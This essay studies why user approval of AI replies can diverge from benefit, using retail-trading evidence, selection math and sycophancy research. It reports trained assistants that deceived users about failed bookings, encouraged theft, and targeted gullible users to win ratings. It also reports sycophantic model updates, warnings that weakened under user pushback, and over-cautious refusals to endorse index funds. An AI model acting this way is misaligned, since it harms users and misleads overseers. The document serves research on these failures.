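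The notifications contained nothing that could help anyone trade better. They increased trading by 11%, so about one trade in ten in that group happened only because of them. By Bernheim and Rangel's method, such trades aren't evidence of whether the person was better off trading, and nobody could identify those trades from the order record alone.

An online experiment is very different from years of trading with one's own savings, but Gathergood and colleagues describe similar results from elsewhere, including one from a real broker. Notifications about price moves of 5% or more increased trading on the American app Robinhood by 25% shortly after people received them. In a Canadian experiment, points worth a few cents at most increased trading by 39%, while a list of the most-traded shares didn't increase trading but steered people toward those shares. Design can clearly change how much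 people trade, though it would be hard to predict which features will do so.

### What traders might be getting for their money

Perhaps retail traders enjoy trading. Many people like following a company they partly own, and for many of the American households the price was modest. The index fund returned 1.4 percentage points a year more than the average household earned. On a $16,000 portfolio, that is about $230 a year, less than many hobbies cost. If the enjoyment was worth that much to the household, it's hard to see any harm.

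The same calculation for the most active fifth gives about $1,000 a year, which is a lot to pay for entertainment on a $16,000 portfolio. Barber and Odean considered whether these people might be trading for fun with a small part of their wealth and investing the rest sensibly. If so, households with most of their wealth in the account should have traded less. About a third of the households had reported their net worth, and 2,333 of those held at least half of it in the account's shares. These households replaced 75% of their portfolio a year, the same as everyone else, and did about as badly.

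This is good evidence against the idea that people were trading with only a small part of their savings. They may still have enjoyed it, but trading for fun is more dangerous with one's main savings.

The losses are harder to justify in India. About three quarters of the traders whose income SEBI knew had declared less than ₹500,000 a year, and that group bore 53% of the losses. They lost roughly ₹83,000 each on average, at least a sixth of a year's declared income.

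Entertainment is also a better justification for trading losses if traders know how much they are losing. The German economists Markus Glaser and Martin Weber asked customers of an online broker to estimate their past returns, then compared the answers with account records. Their 2007 paper reported no correlation distinguishable from zero. People who don't know how much they have lost can't have decided that the fun was worth it. Barber and Odean knew of no study in which ordinary investors expected their trading to make them poorer. They thought it more likely that people were overconfident, or overconfident and having fun, but they inferred this from trades rather than measuring confidence.

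Another possibility is that traders are buying a small chance of a large gain. In *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), Rachana Baid, a dean at the SEBI-founded institute NISM, compares a cheap option to a lottery ticket, with "a known small cost, an unknown vivid gain". The British prize draw fits this explanation, since people changed their behaviour for a prize worth a tenth of a penny on average.

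A taste for lottery-like risk could explain why the American households held shares in so few companies, but not why they traded so much. Someone who wants a long shot can hold one or two risky shares and wait. Replacing the whole portfolio several times a year lowers the expected return without making a big win more likely.

It probably fits Indian option buyers much better for a single contract, but their results over a longer period don't look like a lottery player's, with many small losses and an occasional fortune. Outlook Money reports that the median gain in a profitable quarter was ₹4,366, while the median loss in a losing quarter was ₹10,525. Among people who had both kinds of quarter, 79% lost more in an average losing quarter than they made in an average profitable one. They usually lost, and their wins were small. Some may still have been paying for the hope of a jackpot, but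 most were getting very poor odds.

The most sympathetic explanation is that people trade to find out whether they have a talent for it. Nobody can know without trying, and a few people evidently do have the talent. Risking a modest sum to learn this can be sensible, as long as those who lack the talent then stop. Someone who loses ₹10,525 in a quarter and never trades again may have learned enough to justify the loss.

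Many retail traders stop trading. Most of the Brazilian day traders gave up, and about 4.6 million of the 10.6 million Indians who traded in the year to March 2025 didn't trade at all the following year. Among Indian traders whose total gain or loss over three years was below ₹100,000, only 53–55% continued.

It is less clear that they stopped because of what they had learned. In SEBI's quarterly data, 86–89% of the people who stopped had just made a loss, only slightly more than the 85% or so of all quarterly results that were losses. A loss therefore seems to make traders more likely to stop, but the effect is surprisingly small. If a third of traders stop each quarter and 87.5% of those had just lost, then about 34% of the losers stop, compared with 27% of the winners.

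Large losses didn't make most traders quit either. Of those who had lost more than ₹1 million over three years, 88% kept trading, the same proportion as among those who had made more than ₹1 million. Baid suggests that big losers stay because leaving would make the loss final. That is plausible, but the records can't confirm it. People who trade large sums may just be more committed or richer, and so more likely to continue whether they win or lose. Whatever their reasons, more than 95% of the large losers who continued lost money again.

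Regret would be the most direct evidence for someone who uses reflective endorsement as the standard, but brokers' records cover only orders and balances. Quitting is a poor measure of regret. Among Indian traders who stopped after a loss, the median final loss was 2.2 times their average profit in earlier winning quarters. Some of them surely wished they had never started, but others may have run out of money and would have carried on if they could. And if traders keep losing shares to avoid regret, those who report no regret may not have faced the loss yet.

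Together, these explanations account for a fair amount of the trading. The average American household may have enjoyed trading enough to justify the cost, and many of the Indians and Brazilians who left early may have learned enough to justify theirs. The explanations don't account for households that traded heavily with most of their wealth, people who kept trading despite losing large sums for several years, the tax people paid by selling winners, or the worse shares they swapped into. Some of these people might enjoy trading enough to justify the cost, but nobody has shown that they do, and it would be odd to assume so when they often don't know what it cost them. Harm seems the better explanation for these cases, though this is a judgment about probabilities and relies more than one would like on American evidence from the 1990s.

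### From a trade to a thumbs-up

In-the-moment approval shares several features that make trades poor evidence of a person's interests. The most obvious is that users, like traders, have to decide before they know the result.

Waiting for the result is of limited help because a single result is so noisy. Chague and colleagues found that the most successful of the persistent Brazilian day traders made an average of US$310 a day, with a standard deviation of US$2,560. If the days were independent, it would take about 270 of them to distinguish that average from luck, using a threshold of two standard errors above zero. A user who asks an assistant about one week's options sees one result. In India, about one trader in eight finished the year ahead, so an assistant that encouraged everyone to trade would have had close to a million satisfied users.

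Trading can also be pleasant whatever its financial result. Barber and Odean (2011), in *The Behavior of Individual Investors*, reviewed research showing that investors repeat what they associate with pleasure and avoid what they associate with pain, and called this "naïve reinforcement learning". Selling a share at a profit feels like success even when it means paying tax sooner. Similarly, a user can press thumbs-up just because praise is pleasant to read.

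All this applies mainly to advice with delayed and uncertain results. The loss rates don't carry over at all, so we can't infer that 88% of thumbs-up ratings, or any other percentage, are wrong. Options and futures traders compete against professional firms that profit from their mistakes, but a user who asks for help with a cover letter has no such opponent. People who choose to trade options are also an unusual group.

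A rating is weaker evidence than a trade in one respect, because a user loses nothing by rating an answer wrongly and so has little reason to think hard about it. The traders had good reason to think hard because their own money was at stake, and many still chose badly. But people who have put money into a plan may defend it to avoid admitting a mistake, whereas someone who is only rating an answer has less to defend. I don't know of evidence on which effect is larger.

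The most important difference is that an assistant can influence its own rating. A trading app can send people notifications, but it can't change the share price, and the account balance eventually provides some independent information. An assistant can explain the risk of the options clearly, mention it in passing or leave it out, and that choice will affect the rating before the user knows how the trade turns out. Users can also keep approving of bad advice indefinitely, whereas traders who keep losing eventually run out of money.

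## How training magnifies the difference between approval and benefit

If a developer only measures approval, a small gap between approval and benefit does little damage. Training on approval is riskier because it makes the best-liked answers more common, including those that people like for bad reasons. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern in language models. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Later, the model drifts toward unusual answers whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

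### Choosing the best-liked of 16 answers

Suppose the assistant drafts 16 answers for the user with $20,000 in savings and sends the one the user would like best. This is best-of-N selection, with N = 16. Developers use it to build training data, and it is easier to analyse than reinforcement learning.

A user's approval of an answer is a = u + b. Here u is the answer's benefit to the user, judged by whichever of the three standards one has chosen, and b is everything else that makes the user like the answer, such as praise, confidence or a friendly tone.

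Assume that u and b are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Expected benefit then changes in a straight line with approval, with slope Cov(u, a)/Var(a). The covariance Cov(u, a) is positive if answers with above-average approval tend to have above-average benefit. On average, the best-liked of N answers has approval m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on N. Multiplying that rise in approval, m × SD(a), by the slope gives

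expected change in benefit = m × Cov(u, a) / SD(a).

Since m and SD(a) are positive, selection raises expected benefit only if Cov(u, a) is positive. And because a = u + b, Cov(u, a) equals Var(u) + Cov(u, b), so the condition is

Cov(u, b) > −Var(u).

Approval can therefore remain a useful signal when what helps and what pleases conflict somewhat, but not when they conflict too much. Suppose Var(u) = 1 and Var(b) = 4, so the standard deviation of the other things that please is twice that of benefit. For 16 answers, m is 1.77. If the correlation between u and b is −0.6, then Cov(u, b) is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2 and Cov(u, a) is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The variance of approval is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, and its standard deviation is 1.61.

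| Correlation of u and b | Cov(u, a) | SD(a) | Change in approval | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.24 | +3.96 | +0.79 |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.05 | +3.63 | +0.52 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.61 | +2.85 | −0.22 |

Choosing directly by benefit would have raised benefit by 1.77, so selecting by approval loses more than half of the possible gain even when u and b are unrelated. At a correlation of −0.6, users end up worse off, yet approval still rises by about 2.9, and the developer can see only approval. Selecting from more answers makes this worse. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, m is 3.24, and at the same correlation approval rises by 5.2 while benefit falls by 0.40.

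Fine-tuning has the same tipping point. Fully optimised training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(a/β). If approval a and benefit u are jointly normal, this changes average benefit by Cov(u, a)/β, so average benefit falls when the covariance is negative.

Training selects among answers to the same question, so the covariance between approval and benefit matters only among those answers. A developer might find that the two are strongly correlated across all conversations, mostly because people who ask for recipes get good help and like it. But that correlation is little evidence about the options question, where approval and benefit probably conflict because the useful answers contain bad news and an answer that omits it is more pleasant to read.

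### How a good signal turns bad

When the quantities are normally distributed, more selection enlarges the effect but never changes whether it helps or hurts. The model therefore explains how training magnifies an existing conflict, but not how a signal that works on ordinary answers stops working. To explain that, we need rare answers that score very well for bad reasons.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, each scored with a 60% weight on quality and a 40% weight on superficial appeal. For the options question, the three might be a careful answer, a vague one and dazzling praise.

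| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Vague | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Dazzling | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the model's ordinary answers, which would satisfy most people who checked. Choosing the top-scoring of 4 answers raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, because a set of 4 seldom includes a dazzling answer. Average quality falls back to 0.76 with 16 answers and drops to 0.47 with 100, because at least one of the 100 is nearly always dazzling.

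*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that the effect of selecting highly rated answers depends on where extreme values are more common. If they are more common in the true goal than in the error, selection stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an imperfect score doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. If users rated every answer one point too high, the ranking would be unchanged and the error would do no harm. Other errors can make quality decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

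The rise and fall occurs in practice, and researchers call it reward-model overoptimization. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized answers more strongly for the smaller models' scores, the gold model's score rose and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the gain in true score is at most

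σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true score, K measures how far the trained model drifts from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Picking the best of 16 corresponds to a K of about 1.8 and a maximum gain of 1.9 standard deviations, close to the 1.77 above. Drifting further than the data supports adds no gain and risks overoptimization. More data raises the maximum gain slowly, by only about 40% when p is 1 and M grows from 10,000 to 100 million.

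The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 of its choices as data. For the smallest reward model, a curve of the predicted shape explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score as the amount of data grew.

But these experiments are about the gap between a reward model and the preferences it is meant to predict. The calculation with u and b showed that benefit can fall even when approval is predicted perfectly. With a correlation of −0.6, more preference data would just help the developer find the harmful answers more reliably.

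Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes overoptimization in chatbots deployed on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained 15 versions to be more engaging. For most versions, a reward model based on user traffic scored the new version's replies above the old one's 50–65% of the time. For the twelfth version that share rose to 70.7%, but in a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9% on one measure. The previous version had raised the same measure by 18.2%. Emoji use also jumped around this time.

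Meta noticed the problem within weeks because engagement, its real target, is easy to measure. A developer whose real target is users' benefit would not notice a similar drop in benefit unless it measured benefit separately. Most of the versions Meta released raised engagement, so the programme was otherwise a success by its own standard.

### Where the extra approval comes from

Some answers please users without helping them. Praise for the options plan can be harmful even if it contains no false statements about options, mainly because it takes the place of something useful.

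Other answers make users too optimistic about outcomes, such as by leaving out how often such contracts expire worthless. Users then approve of the answer because they expect an outcome that is unlikely. This approval should fall once they see the result, so some researchers simulate hindsight before asking for a rating.

Answers can also change what users want. An assistant that praises every bold trade might, over some months, lead a cautious saver to like large bets. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalized systems could gradually shift preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them. Then u has no fixed value, at least for standards based on what the person wants or endorses. That saver may approve of the assistant even in hindsight, though the lost savings still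 count on the welfare standard.

Real conversations provide evidence of misplaced optimism and other false beliefs, but much less evidence of changes in what users want. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that sycophantic validation was the most common way the assistant risked distorting users' beliefs. False precision about things nobody can know came next, and outright fabrication was rare. About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users still seemed to believe it and showed no regret.

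Users also asked for moral verdicts and seemed to accept them. The researchers found no case in which someone had clearly made a judgement against their own values, though this would be hard to detect from a single conversation. This kind of study also can't establish whether training on approval caused any of the behaviour.

### When preference data amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of the covariance condition that doesn't assume normal distributions. Each possible answer to a question that contains a false belief gets a mark of 1 if it agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the idealised case, training makes agreement more common exactly when this mark has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) across the starting model's answers to that question, where r is the reward model's score.

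Gentle training favors agreeing answers if they have the higher average score. Strong training can favor them even if their average is lower, because a few very high scores can outweigh it, as the dazzling answer's did. Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule based on each score's rank.

The effect is small if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, but a low starting rate gives only limited protection. With the score gap of 1.5 and β of 0.5 used earlier, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 20, so a model that agreed 1% of the time would then agree about 17% of the time.

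A reward model learns its scores from people's choices, so Shapira and colleagues also asked which choices make it favour agreement. They assumed unlimited data to rule out errors from small samples. The result depends on the pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it in these pairs is positive.

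Gentle training can reduce agreement even when raters lean toward it in most pairs. Suppose raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the user's belief is absurd. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.28, so gentle training would reduce agreement. A few clear rejections of dangerous flattery can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

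Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

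So on most of these questions, optimization moved answers toward the truth. This counts in favour of preference data, but the questions had known answers, and raters can look up a fact more easily than they can judge an investment plan.

User ratings may also be worse than the contractors' ratings that developers have traditionally used. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if people favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with every thumbs-up. They haven't tested this.

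### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when an assistant is trained mainly on user feedback. They used language models to play the users because such experiments would be costly and possibly unethical with real people.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and about 128,000 opening messages across four settings. In the first, users talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, overspending or drug use. In the second, they asked for a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that only the assistant could see. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own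 views.

After each conversation, a language model rated the assistant's replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a method that learns from good and bad examples without pairing them. The retrained assistant talked to more users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

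When all the users were open to manipulation, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant falsely told people their bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreed with extreme political views. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit, wanted permission to sell medication from work to pay for more cards. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised watching the inventory so nobody would notice.

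Not everyone would realistically reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users open to manipulation to 2% in the therapy setting. Each conversation began with notes about the user, as if from the assistant's memory. The notes described the 2% as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the others sensible advice. For example, it told a restaurant owner who shouted at his staff to explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but to shout more when they described him as thinking the chatbot infallible.

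The assistant learned this difference in training, without anyone programming it. Most users gave high ratings to sensible advice, while the 2% gave them to encouragement, so an assistant that could tell the groups apart earned the highest total. Approval and benefit went together for 98% of users and conflicted for the rest, and training shaped the assistant's behavior toward each group separately. Because the second group was so small, an average over all users would still have looked good.

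In later tests, with half the users open to manipulation, the assistant learned to tell the two groups apart even faster when the only clue in the notes was whether the user liked red or blue than when the notes mentioned gullibility. When both groups sent identical opening messages, it had to rely on their next replies and made more mistakes, giving harmful answers in about 75% of conversations with users open to manipulation and 20% of those with the others.

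Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety data into every round, up to 75% of the training examples. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They didn't isolate the cause, but it was probably that the safety data covered general harmful requests while the ratings kept rewarding encouragement for particular users, and a model can learn both at once. The scores on standard tests fit this explanation, since they improved more than the behaviour did. With safety data in the mix, the therapy assistant scored 0.04 on a toxicity test, compared with 0.12 before any of this training, and it also looked less sycophantic.

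They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from falsely confirming bookings to talking users out of making them. For example, it told one film fan that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

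These results depend on how the users were simulated. The manipulable users reliably rewarded bad advice because the researchers had instructed the model playing them to do so, and in the setting about trying something harmful, users always felt good after making the harmful choice. The experiments therefore show what behaviour training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. The models were also small by current standards, though similar behaviour appeared in others with up to 27 billion parameters. Developers normally combine user feedback with many other signals, which might limit this behaviour better than the safety data did here.

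### Limiting optimization and correcting the reward

The simplest remedy is to optimize less. After its twelfth version failed, Meta set an ideal of 60% and a ceiling of 65% for how often the reward model should prefer a new version. The next three versions raised engagement again. Meta also decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up, and uses these predictions only to help rank candidate replies. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and then give the final answer a thumbs-up, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favours long answers over useful questions.

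Limits like these protect against a reward model's errors on unusual answers. They work less well when approval itself conflicts with benefit. In the case with a correlation of −0.6, a limit reduces the harm, but only zero optimization avoids it. In the example with three answers, stopping at 4 is best, but a developer would need to know the answers' true quality to find that out. Meta could choose its ceiling because it had engagement figures to check it against.

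Another option is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making agreement more common. In the example with two equally likely answers and a score gap of 1.5, the penalty is 1.5, and the assistant goes back to encouraging the user half the time. That is better than 95%, but the penalty only restores the starting model's behaviour, which may already be too agreeable. It also requires a way to detect agreement with a false belief, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes too. Earlier work had shown that penalties of this kind can reduce sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues left open whether their smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training.

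*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into five parts, including factual correctness and resistance to social pressure. This split suits questions where the user disputes evidence that a grader can check, but not the options question.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests a correction by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training answers. The corrected reward model was less likely than a standard one to favor flattering but wrong answers. But a phrase that researchers inserted is much easier to look for than an omission that reassures the user.

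Even a successful correction to the reward may not fix the assistant's behaviour. Meta removed every emoji from the replies before its reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the assistant copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) replaces preference labels with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule designed for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The rule is used to compare a group of the model's own answers to the same question. This reduced sycophancy, apparently because the rule rewards rarer answers more, which may help when the common answer is flattery. But rarer answers aren't necessarily better, and in the example with three answers the rarest was the worst.

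## What users' ratings of AI assistants have been found to reward

Williams and colleagues told simulated users to reward bad advice. Studying real users is harder because it requires both their ratings and a separate measure of whether the advice was good. Financial advice is one of the few subjects where researchers have had both.

### Which financial adviser people preferred

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at a university to get investment advice from an AI, and got usable data from 60. Each participant played one of three investors, described in a 150- to 200-word story. One liked fast-growing healthcare companies, another wanted steady dividends, and the third took risks on undervalued companies. The AI first asked about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four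 shares with it in separate conversations, and ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. All the AI advisers ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

A financial expert had already scored each share from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. Takayanagi and colleagues judged an adviser by how closely participants' rankings matched the expert's, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0 for people who rank at random. With four shares and no ties,

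ρ = 1 − D/10,

where D adds up the squared differences between each share's two ranks. Someone who agrees with the expert except for swapping the top two shares has D = 1 + 1 = 2 and a score of 0.8.

In one comparison, 31 of the participants each tried two advisers. The researchers had instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and somewhat anxious. Participants didn't know about these instructions.

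| Measure | Extroverted | Conscientious | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | None reported |
| Willingness to use the adviser (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.89 | p = 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.27 | p = 0.18 |
| Gave good suggestions (1–7) | 5.54 | 5.42 | p = 0.43 |
| Emotional trust (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.04 | p = 0.60 |

People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although its users made worse choices. That preference is probably real, because its p-value is 0.035 even after a standard correction, which multiplies each p-value by seven because the questionnaire had seven questions. People whose preferences both advisers had captured reasonably well also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted adviser (p = 0.034), but that result isn't significant after the same correction.

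The evidence that the extroverted adviser gave worse advice is much weaker. If people ranked four shares at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. Averages over 31 people would then have a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.15. The observed difference is 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance.

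There is a plausible reason for it, though. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and the conscientious one more negative and uncertain words, both statistically significant differences. Takayanagi and colleagues also read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser dwelt on a share's strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks. An adviser who mentions more risks will usually sound less sure, and seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident.

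The other 29 participants compared an adviser personalised to the investor's preferences with one that wasn't. Their rankings matched the expert's better with the personalised adviser, at 0.31 against 0.11. When the AI had captured more than half of the preferences, the score rose to 0.48, a statistically significant improvement. When it had captured fewer, the score was −0.23, worse than ranking at random. Some of this gap may come from the participants, since someone who misread the story would describe the investor wrongly and also rank the shares badly.

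The ratings barely reflected any of this. When asked whether the adviser understood their needs, people gave an average of 5.72 to the adviser that had been told about those needs and 5.76 to the one that hadn't. Ratings differed significantly only on whether the adviser provided the necessary financial knowledge (5.97 for the personalised adviser against 5.52 for the other, p = 0.026), and that difference isn't significant after the correction either. With 29 people, the study could have missed a small difference. But if users can't tell whether an adviser knows anything about them, their approval can do little to reward advisers that do.

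These participants were choosing for an imaginary investor, with no money at stake. People might question an adviser more closely about their own savings, although retail traders, who have every reason to be careful, still lose a lot of money. The expert ranked shares by how well they suited the investor's stated preferences, not by whether they made money.

### Clear fraud and legal but costly trades

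Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, found that AI assistants did not simply endorse whatever an excited investor brought to them, although one might expect them to if they are trained on user approval and users like confidence and good cheer. The experiment used seven models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, and 12 investments. Six of the investments were frauds or had returns too good to be believed, such as 40% a year with no volatility. In half of the 3,360 conversations, the user opened by asking for an honest assessment. In the other half, the user was already keen to invest. Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults to play the adviser.

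No model endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply, while 13–14% of the people did. The warnings were no weaker for enthusiastic users, averaging 4.64 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 4.57 for neutral users.

The user then pushed back, for example by claiming to have done some research or saying that other people were investing. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points on average, about half their original strength. In one conversation it dropped the warning and offered a checklist for going ahead. Warnings from Llama and the full GPT-4o weakened by less than a point, while those from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. Across all the models, a reply switched to endorsing the investment in only 9 of 3,350 cases.

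Between 16% and 26% of people reported that they had stopped warning the user, depending on the type of fraud and the opening message, compared with 0–8% of the models' replies. Some of this difference comes from how Powdthavee measured it, because people reported on themselves while an AI judge graded the models. When the same judge graded people's written replies, it found that 4–12% of those facing a keen user had dropped their warnings.

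Powdthavee's experiment tested finished assistants, after all their training, including training for safety. Powdthavee didn't collect users' ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether users liked the warnings. Powdthavee suggests that safety rules may override the tendency to please when the signs of fraud are clear. If so, training on approval can do little harm in areas where a developer has another strong, correct signal.

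Clear fraud is the easiest kind of bad investment to build such a signal for. Arithmetic rules out a 40% return with no volatility, and regulators publish descriptions of common scams, so a grader can mark an endorsement as wrong without knowing anything about the user or waiting to see how the investment turns out.

The call options in our example are legal, and whether to buy them depends on the odds, the price, and how much of the $20,000 the user can afford to lose. Costly trading is even harder for a grader to catch, because the damage often comes from many small trades that can each look reasonable.

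Powdthavee's experiment included three legal but risky products: a peer-to-peer lending platform, a property fund that borrows heavily, and a fund of high-yield corporate bonds. The models endorsed these in 0.5% of first replies, compared with 41% for people, so their caution extends beyond fraud. The models differed much more in how strongly they warned, from 1.93 for Gemini to 3.60 for Claude. None of the legal products involved options or frequent trading.

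Caution also has a drawback, since users who are warned about everything may learn to ignore the warnings. The models endorsed ordinary investments, such as a fund tracking the S&P 500, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

In a follow-up test, Powdthavee added instructions to maximise user satisfaction. Every reply about a fraud still contained a warning, but the warnings were 0.44 points weaker on average. A similar drop might leave very little warning about an investment that deserves only a mild one.

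The best evidence on everyday share tips comes from *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2025). The study used 15,206 posts from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum for retail investors, in which users made the case for or against a particular share. The researchers had a small chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, reply to each post, and compared its replies with those people had written. To measure tone, they asked a language model how likely the share was to rise, first based on the post alone and then on the post and a reply together.

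With the chat model as the judge, AI replies raised this probability by 0.03 on average and human replies lowered it by 0.23, a gap of 0.26. With the untuned version of the same model as the judge, human replies also raised the probability slightly, and the gap was 0.11. AI replies were more optimistic under both judges, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which judge was used.

The AI replies were more optimistic than people's even when the post was gloomy, whereas simply agreeing with the investor would have made them gloomier. Whether the encouragement comes from flattery or from a general bias in favor of shares hardly matters to a user who wants to buy call options. It matters more to developers, because penalizing agreement with the user wouldn't remove a bias that also appears in replies to pessimists.

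Balasubramaniam and colleagues also found that the untuned version of Mistral wrote less optimistic replies. When the untuned model was the judge, the average gap between its replies and human replies was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the chat model. So something in post-training or the chat format made the replies more optimistic, though the comparison doesn't show whether human preferences were the cause. Telling the chat model that it was a professional investor reduced its gap by only about 14%.

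The study covers one small model from 2023, and nobody rated the replies. Optimism about shares is not always bad advice. But replies that make buying sound a little better could cost people a lot in total if they reach a great many who already trade too much.

### Thumbs data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in which real users' ratings helped make an assistant worse. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

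The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI said that each had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One of the changes was the extra reward based on thumbs data, which the company still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

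A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the thumbs signal scores the encouraging answer about the options 1.5 points above the cautious one, while OpenAI's other signals together score the cautious one 1 point higher. If thumbs have a weight of 0.3 and the other signals 0.7, the cautious answer wins by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 points. Raise the weight on thumbs to 0.45 and the encouraging answer wins by 0.675 − 0.55 = 0.125. The ratings themselves haven't changed at all. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

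User approval also influenced the decision to launch, since good results with users outweighed some testers' doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style but had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy.

Within days, users were complaining that the model was fawning, even though the same kind of people had approved of it in tests. Perhaps people enjoy praise at first but tire of it with repetition. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first statement, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A minority may also have disliked the model from the start without this being visible in the average.

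The episode is good evidence that short-term ratings can miss sycophancy that later becomes obvious. It is weaker evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as early. A version of the model trained with every change except the thumbs signal could settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published results for one.

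### Being told you were right

Research on advice about personal conflicts is more controlled, because researchers have deliberately varied the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They found that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

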